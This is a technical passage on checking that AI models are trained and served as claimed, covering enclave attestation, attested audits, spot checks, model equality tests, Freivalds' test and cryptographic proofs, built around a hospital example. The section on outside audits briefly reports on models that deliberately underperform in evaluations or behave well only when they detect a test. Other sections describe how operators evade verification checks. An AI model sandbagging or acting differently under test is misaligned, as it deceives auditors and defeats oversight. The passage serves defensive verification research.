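Signing a record took about 3 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took 0.7 seconds. Much of the remaining overhead comes from running the tasks in separate VMs, which have to send the model to one another. LeNet slows down the most in relative terms because it trains so quickly that small delays take up a large share of the total time.

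The prototype is better evidence of speed than of security. Exclaves need a small change to the firmware of AMD's security processor, but AMD does not let outsiders modify that firmware. The prototype therefore uses a virtual security chip, which is software running in a more privileged part of the same VM. Its signing key is in the VM's memory, where the finished design is not supposed to keep any secrets. The timing results should still hold, because a report from the real security processor took less than 7 milliseconds.

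#### Attested property cards and provenance chains

Developers often publish a model card, a document that describes how they trained a model and how well it performed. Readers normally have to take these statements on trust. *Laminator* (2024) proposes cards whose statements come with attestations from the TEE that ran the training or evaluation. A buyer receives the attestations and related certificates in one bundle and checks them against the processor manufacturer's certificates. The proof of concept uses Intel SGX, but the design does not depend on it.

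*Atlas* (2025) covers a model's history from data preparation to deployment. Each new attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for all inputs that passed verification, so a buyer can start with the finished model and work backwards. VerifiableFL's records, by contrast, contain only hashes of data and code, and an auditor connects the records afterwards. Either method would expose the operator who trained on the unfiltered scans, provided that the consent program was itself attested and the hospital insisted on seeing its record.

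### An outside audit on the developer's machines

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the language model that drafts its letters is safe. An outside auditor has test questions, but the developer won't hand over the model's weights. The auditor won't hand over the questions either, because the developer could train the model to answer them. If the developer runs the tests, it can test a different model or invent the score.

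Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the tests in an enclave that neither side can look into:

1. The enclave starts from publicly available software, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions.
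3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the tests in a sandbox and reduces the results to a single score.
4. It publishes an attestation with the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A public log stores this record.
5. When the hospital later uses the model, another enclave compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the question, the model and the score.

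The design addresses several of the gaps above. Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software and compare its hash. Each user's session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage, so the operator has no old conversation to restore. The model's hash can be used to check that the model in later use is the one that was tested. A developer cannot secretly repeat the audit and keep the best score, because the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for each new enclave.

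The score is only as informative as the tests. Encryption hides the questions from the developer, but the model must receive them unencrypted, and Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately perform badly in evaluations. A model could also behave well when it detects a test and badly afterwards. In either case, the score would be misleading even though the attestation records it correctly.

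#### What the prototype showed

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in an AWS Nitro enclave. The enclave had limited memory and no GPU, so the researchers reduced the weights to 4 bits each. They asked 500 questions from each of three tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model in the enclave answered 51.4% correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the enclave, so the enclave probably made no difference. The model gave about 12 toxic answers out of 500 (2.4%) in the enclave and about 13 (2.6%) on the GPU.

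The gap on MMLU matters because the protocol also allows a developer to audit a reduced model and deploy the full one. An enclave does the conversion and attests that the reduced model came from the full one. The two can still behave differently, so the reduced model's score is only an estimate for the full model that the hospital uses.

Protection was expensive in this form:

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
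|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without protection | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by its own prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much. The lower figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. The audit was cheap in absolute terms, but slow. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

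Most of this cost comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one. That estimate may be too high, because Asad and Grunseid found losses of only a few per cent for well-configured models on newer GPUs.

#### Who could still cheat

AWS designs the Nitro hardware and operates the machines. The prototype therefore gives the auditor evidence for checking a developer who rents a machine from AWS, but everyone has to trust AWS. If the developer owns the machines, the audit needs a processor from a company such as Intel or AMD. The design is compatible with their TEEs, but the researchers have not built that version. A developer who owns the machines would also have physical access to the hardware that attests to the developer's test score, and a strong reason to attach an interposer.

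Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. A developer would then have to break every TEE to deceive every reader. But each TEE receives the weights and the test questions, so an attacker who breaks any one TEE can steal both.

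## Checking results without trusting the hardware

A hospital that does not want to depend on a chip's secret keys can check the results by repeating part of the work, comparing the outputs with those of the genuine model, testing the arithmetic with random numbers, or asking the operator for a cryptographic proof. These methods test only whether the operator ran the agreed model, not whether that model is good.

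### Repeating a random sample of the work

Suppose the cloud company has run the safety filter on 100,000 draft letters and has replaced a fraction f of the results. The engineer picks k drafts at random and runs the genuine filter on them at the hospital. Each pick misses the replaced results with probability 1 − f, so the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the company replaced 1% of the results and she checks 300, her chance of catching at least one replacement is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep that chance when the fraction replaced, f, is smaller, she needs to check about 3/f results, which is 3,000 if the company replaced one in a thousand. The number of checks hardly depends on the total number of letters. The same 300 work for 100,000 letters or a million, so she checks a smaller share of the results in a larger job.

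The formula holds only if the company cannot predict which results she will check, so it must return all of them before she chooses. Planted drafts can fail because the company may recognise them, but here she checks ordinary drafts. To check them, she needs the filter's weights and a computer she trusts, or a second company that does not collude with the first, as in Hohl's scheme of reference states.

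She must also be able to tell a false result from a genuine one. If her comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest results, an honest company has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm over 300 checks, which is as high as her chance of catching the cheat. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to 0.3%. A rate that low is hard to achieve for language models, because two machines running the same model correctly often produce different text.

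#### Rounding differences between honest machines

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers to compute a single value, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many customers' requests the machine is processing.

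The differences are tiny, but they matter when two possible next tokens have almost the same score. One machine may then choose a different token from the other, and the rest of the answer can diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times, always took the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several commercial services and never got exactly the text that their own copy of the model produced.

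Software that always performs the additions in the same order can remove these differences if both machines have the same hardware and run the same program. Otherwise the hospital has to tolerate some disagreement, and a dishonest operator may be able to substitute a cheaper model whose results stay within that tolerance.

#### Comparing the model's internal numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model instead of its words. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers for each token. After every 32 new tokens, the operator records the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions, because rounding affects large numbers least. Each position and its number form a point, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most 127 passes through all 128 points. The operator can therefore store the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes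 each, instead of the points themselves. With two more bytes of bookkeeping, the record takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the numbers from 32 tokens.

To check an answer, the hospital runs the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This is faster than writing the answer, which takes one pass per token. Karvonen and colleagues report a speedup of 3 to 5 times in practice, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports up to 100 times. The hospital then compares its 128 numbers with the operator's. Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or the mantissas are too far apart.

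| What the operator ran | Exponents that differed, of 128 |
|---|---|
| The agreed model, with other GPUs or other attention software | At most 28 |
| The agreed model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after studying the errors in these same experiments. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works. Ong and colleagues found a much smaller gap between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues report that the fixed threshold fails to detect minor changes such as quantisation.

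The operator can also get around the hospital's check by writing the answer with a small, cheap model and then running the large model over the finished text once. This produces a genuine record, so the check will pass even though the large model might never have written that answer.

*INTELLECT-2* describes a practical use of TOPLOC. The project trained a language model partly on text generated by contributors' untrusted computers. Its validators can check a random sample of that text, reward valid work and penalise invalid work. Contributors do not know which text the validators will check, so a large enough penalty can deter cheating even if the validators check only a small share.

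#### Sharing the random seed

Karvonen and colleagues closed the loophole by checking how the operator chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. To choose among them, many serving programs add random noise gᵢ to each score and take the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. If the hospital knows the seed for the noise, it can compute the same totals and see which token the machine should have picked.

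Suppose the scores for "small" and "slight" are 5.0 and 4.8, the noise is 0.1 and 0.4, and T is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.2, so the machine should write "slight". If the company's answer has "small" instead, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding on an honest machine might occasionally explain. A token with a total of 1.2 would leave a gap of 4.0, which rounding could hardly explain. The method, Token-DiFR, averages these gaps over many tokens.

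In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. But more than 95% often matched under minor faults too, so the hospital needs many tokens to detect a small change. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a milder change, in which the machine stored its working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision. With one mixture-of-experts model, honest runs on different kinds of GPU varied so much that the standard version of the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The test detected the rise when the checker used the same hardware as the operator.

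A shared seed also makes the test harder to cheat than a simpler test that measures how surprising the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated the simpler test by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its average matched the original model's, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model.

Their second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal numbers as TOPLOC does. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC, so they recommend using it together with their first method when the stakes are high.

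The hospital needs the model's weights for any of these checks, so it cannot check a model whose developer keeps them secret. The service must also accept a seed and use a known method of choosing tokens. If the service does not accept a seed, the hospital can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, and check whether the machine always took the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero. An operator could single out requests with a seed in the same way, so the hospital should send a seed with every request, not only those it intends to check.

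### Testing which model an API serves

Many companies offer language models through an API, which lets a customer's program send questions and receive answers. The customer pays for a particular model, but the company could save money by quantising it or serving a smaller one. A customer who cannot reproduce individual answers can still test whether the answers as a whole match the statistical pattern of the advertised model.

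#### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and measures how similar the answers are. Their simplest good measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It gives a distance between the API's answers and the reference answers:

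distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two API answers share 14, and a reference answer and an API answer share 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the two sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to 0. To judge whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the distance is at least 4.

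Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, so it flagged them in about three of every four trials. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When they compared the answers letter by letter, which works for models with different tokens, the test detected every swap between unrelated models. It detected a swap between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, although that swap would save an operator a lot of money.

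In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. With their strict threshold, they would have expected fewer than one flag by chance. By their measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

An endpoint can be flagged because the company used a different setting or made a mistake, so a flag does not prove fraud. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that for weeks stopped the most likely tokens from appearing. They also mention a comparison by Moonshot AI in which some companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model were only 61–72% similar to the reference in how they used tools. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that no tested company saw the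 results before publication.

#### Substitutions that the tests miss

Cai and colleagues found that an operator can often avoid detection by serving a quantised model. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, and the classifiers were right 49–52% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help, since it can rarely state its size or precision correctly and the operator can instruct it to give another name.

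They also found the two-sample test weaker than Gao and colleagues had. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, its power stayed below 20%. For larger models, it worked when the operator replaced every answer. When the operator replaced only 20% of answers, it raised the alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Much of this loss comes from how the distance is calculated. If the operator replaces a fraction p of the answers, their average features shift by p times as much as if it had replaced them all. The distance is the square of that shift, so it falls to p² of its full value. At p = 0.2 the distance is 4% of its full value, and the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it as reliably. A spot check suffers much less. If the auditor can recognise each false answer, 14 checks give a 95% chance of detecting an operator that replaces 20% of them.

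An operator may also recognise an audit, for example because someone sends the same prompt ten times or uses questions from a well-known benchmark. The operator can then send those requests to the genuine model and all others to the cheap one. The hospital could make its audits harder to recognise by using its own ordinary letters as prompts.

Some APIs return the probability that the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, because even quantisation changes them. But the probabilities also vary somewhat between machines that run the model as claimed, and the operator can stop supplying them. In March 2025, four of the eleven companies that Cai and colleagues surveyed supplied none.

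#### Audits in 2026

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It applied the two-sample test to eight model configurations at three of these services. Answers from one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from those of the official models on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. A separate fingerprinting method gave broadly similar results. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

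*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a method meant to identify which model an intermediary has substituted and, if the intermediary mixes two models, to estimate the share of requests that go to the substitute. Its main benchmark has 16 models from 10 families, so it includes swaps between closely related models.

For a proprietary model, the auditor's only reference is the developer's own API. The tests can show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, or that the developer's service has changed over time, but they can't show that the developer serves the model it describes.

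### Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checker can test a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the operator claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The ordinary way to compute AB takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, Freivalds published a cheaper test. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and asks whether

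A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, and the checker does this three times, for Br, then A(Br), then Cr. With n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the full product.

#### A worked example

Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the operator returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with one wrong entry.

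If the checker picks r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50). But Cr = (22, 51), so the test catches the error. If the checker picks r = (1, 0), then Br = (5, 7), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (19, 43). The false product passes because the column that contains the error is multiplied by zero. Only two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), catch this error.

#### Why the error is at most one half

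No false product can do better than this. Let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors. The test passes only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d in row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is

d·rⱼ + (a sum that does not involve rⱼ)

Choosing all the other entries of r first fixes the sum of their terms. At most one of the two values of rⱼ can then make the total zero, and the checker picks between them with a coin toss. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and t independent vectors reduce this bound to 2⁻ᵗ. With twenty vectors, the probability is less than one in a million, and for n = 4,096 the check still takes about 68 times fewer multiplications than the full product. A checker that picks the entries of r from a larger range needs fewer vectors.

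The operator must not know r before it returns C. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column.

#### Slalom

The hospital could run Freivalds' test itself, but the operator would have to send it the intermediate results of each of the network's many layers. Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 system, Slalom, puts the checker next to the GPU instead. It runs a small trusted program in an SGX enclave and gives the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU. For each layer, the enclave sends the input to the GPU, checks the product that comes back, and applies the simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative numbers with zero).

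The weights W stay the same for every image, so the enclave can choose a secret vector r and compute s = Wr in advance. When the GPU returns y as the value of xW for an input x, the enclave checks that y·r = x·s. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 17 million. Slalom rounds the inputs and weights to whole numbers so that a correct answer matches exactly. Tramèr and Boneh reported 6 to 20 times the throughput of running standard image classifiers entirely inside the enclave.

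Slalom still relies on trusted hardware. The hospital no longer has to trust the GPU, but it has to attest the checking program, and someone who can tamper with the processor's memory could defeat the check.

#### VeriAttn

Attention, the step in which the model weighs each token against the earlier ones, makes language models harder to divide in this way. A 6,000-token question produces a table of 36 million entries in each part of each attention layer. The model must apply an exponential function to these entries, which is slow on an ordinary processor. A system like Slalom would also send the whole table from the GPU to the trusted program and back.

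*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced VeriAttn, which leaves the exponentials on the GPU and checks them too. It uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Suppose two entries have scores 1 and 2, and the trusted program has secretly chosen the powers 3 and 1. An honest GPU returns e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e² ≈ 7.389. Raising each value to its power and multiplying the results gives 2.718³ × 7.389 ≈ 148.4. The natural logarithm of this is 5, which matches 3 × 1 + 1 × 2. If the GPU had returned 8 for the second entry, the logarithm would have been 5.08. The trusted program computes one logarithm for each row of the table instead of thousands of exponentials.

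The exponentials are not whole numbers, so an honest product no longer matches exactly. VeriAttn therefore uses a version of Freivalds' test with a vector of Gaussian random numbers, and accepts any difference up to a tolerance ε. If σ is the size of the largest error in any row, a false product passes with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the same function as in the robustness certificates. With an error ten times the tolerance, this is about 8%, and ten independent vectors reduce it to about 1 in 100 billion. An error exactly as large as the tolerance would still pass about 2% of the time, and smaller errors pass more often.

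Chen and colleagues tested the checks on Qwen3-14B by altering numbers that the GPU had returned. They changed numbers with an absolute value above 1 by 1% and smaller ones by 0.01, which can be many times the value of a number close to zero. The checks caught the change in all 1,000 trials of each kind and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean runs. But the researchers made these changes at random, and an attacker would look for errors that stay within the tolerance and still alter the answer. The experiment does not show whether such errors exist.

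The checks themselves were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the same work in the trusted program. For whole models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the gains were smaller:

| Task | Compared with a Slalom-style division | Compared with running everything in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 6,000-token question | 2.6–3.4 times faster | 3.1–5.2 times faster |
| Writing a 10,000-token answer | 3.9–5.4 times faster | 2.2–3.2 times faster |

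The second row implies that, for long answers, the Slalom-style division was slower than not using the GPU at all, because it moved so much data back and forth. Chen and colleagues did not compare against an unprotected GPU, so these figures do not show the total slowdown from protection. VeriAttn's main advantage over a GPU with its own confidential mode is that it works with any GPU. However, VeriAttn does not hide the data from the GPU, so a hospital would not want to use it in this form for patients' letters.

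### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

An operator can also prove that it ran a computation correctly to someone who trusts none of its hardware. For a language model, the proof supports a claim of this form:

*Running program F on input x, with the weights that have commitment c, gives output y.*

A commitment, which resembles a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. Checking the proof takes the hospital far less work than running the model, and an operator that ran something else has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true, so a developer could use one without disclosing a proprietary model. As Allen and colleagues note, people often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", even if it hides nothing.

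A proof of training would support a similar claim, that the agreed program turned the committed data and starting weights into the committed final weights. If the claim also covered the random numbers, it would rule out data reordering and the backdoors that enter through the first layer. Neither kind of proof shows that the data are true or that the program is safe. The hospital also needs evidence, such as the developer's signature, that c belongs to the model it agreed to use.

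#### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

Many of these systems use the sum-check protocol, which lets a checker confirm a very long sum without adding it up. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the method suits neural networks. A small example has only four terms. Let

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

The operator claims that the values of g with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11. They are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true, but the checker avoids computing them:

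1. The operator sends the function it gets by adding over y only, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 7x + 2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The function gives 37, which becomes the new claim.
3. The operator sends g(5, y) = 15y + 11. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 + 26 = 37, as claimed.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 4. The function gives 71. The checker computes g(5, 4) directly and also gets 71, so it accepts.

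If the operator had claimed 12, it would have had to send a different straight line in the first step. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so a random x almost certainly exposes the difference later, provided the checker picks it from a very large range. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

#### From SafetyNets to ZKTorch

SafetyNets, by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), was an early system of this kind for neural networks. Such proofs work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so SafetyNets handled networks that square their intermediate values instead of applying the usual non-linear functions. Later systems support more functions but still have to translate the model. Ong and colleagues point out that the translation can make the model less accurate and that the operator cannot produce the proof with its normal, optimised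 serving software.

The proofs remain very slow to produce for language models. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a compact image classifier. Karvonen and colleagues give figures for two newer systems:

| System | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 986 seconds to produce the commitment, 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model |
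| ZKTorch (2025) | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token |

Ong and colleagues describe zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to check a proof. Karvonen and colleagues read it as the time to produce one, which is more plausible because zkLLM's developers said they could produce a proof for a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes, and 803 seconds is about 13 minutes.

Both groups multiply these times by 2,000 tokens and conclude that one long answer would need 23 days for commitments and 18 more days for the second step. This is probably too pessimistic, because a commitment to the weights can be reused while the weights stay the same. A single pass over the finished text also gives the model's scores at every position, so one larger proof could in principle cover the whole answer. Even so, a doctor who waits a few seconds for a letter would not wait a quarter of an hour for the proof. Chen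 and colleagues ran zkLLM's method on an 8-billion-weight model and found it about 100 times slower than VeriAttn.

Proofs may still suit a small model whose answers matter a great deal, or a result that someone will check months later. Training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because the proof must cover every update to the weights. If proving one update took a minute, proving 10,000 would take about a week.

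#### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a kind of evidence for training that takes less computation and relies on spot checks rather than a cryptographic proof. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings and a list of the examples used in between. A checker starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the next stretch of training and checks whether the result is close to the next saved set. It repeats only some stretches, giving priority to those in which the weights changed most.

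The checker has to accept small differences because honest training runs vary. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing record would take at least as much work as training the model. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported an attack that could take less work than honest training. The attacker starts with finished weights, invents a series of saved weights that leads to them, and slightly alters the training examples until training on them appears to turn each set of saved weights into the next.

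Fang and colleagues found further forgeries in 2023 that exploit the tolerance and the rule for choosing which stretches to check. A forger can invent weights that move by less than the tolerance at each step, so every step passes whatever the examples were. If the checker examines only the largest movements, the forger can produce those by real training and invent the rest.

The checker could stop the second trick by choosing stretches at random after the trainer has handed over the whole record. To stop the first, the checker needs a much tighter tolerance, which requires training that gives nearly the same weights on every honest machine. Fixing the data and its order in advance would also prevent the forger from adjusting the examples afterwards.

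### The four methods and attestation compared

The costs below come from different models and machines, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | What the hospital must assume | Cost | Largest models in the tests above | What can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a random sample | The operator cannot predict the sample, and the hospital has the weights | One pass per checked answer, cheaper than writing it | 70 billion weights (Ong and colleagues) | Rare replacements, and changes no larger than honest rounding |
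| Statistical tests on outputs | The operator treats test prompts like any others, and a genuine reference exists | Under $1 per audit (Gao and colleagues) | Any model with an API and a reference | Light quantisation, and replacement of a minority of answers |
| Freivalds' test in a TEE | The random vector stays secret, and nobody has broken the processor | 2–5 times faster than using the TEE alone (Chen and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | Errors within the tolerance |
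| Cryptographic proof | Standard cryptographic assumptions hold, and the commitment belongs to the agreed weights | About 13 minutes per pass or 44 minutes per token | 13 billion weights | A bad model or false input |
| Remote attestation | The signing keys are secret, and the isolation works | 3% less output on a busy H100, 15% with one request at a time (Cai and colleagues) | 397 billion weights (NVIDIA) | A bad model or false input, and physical attacks by the operator |
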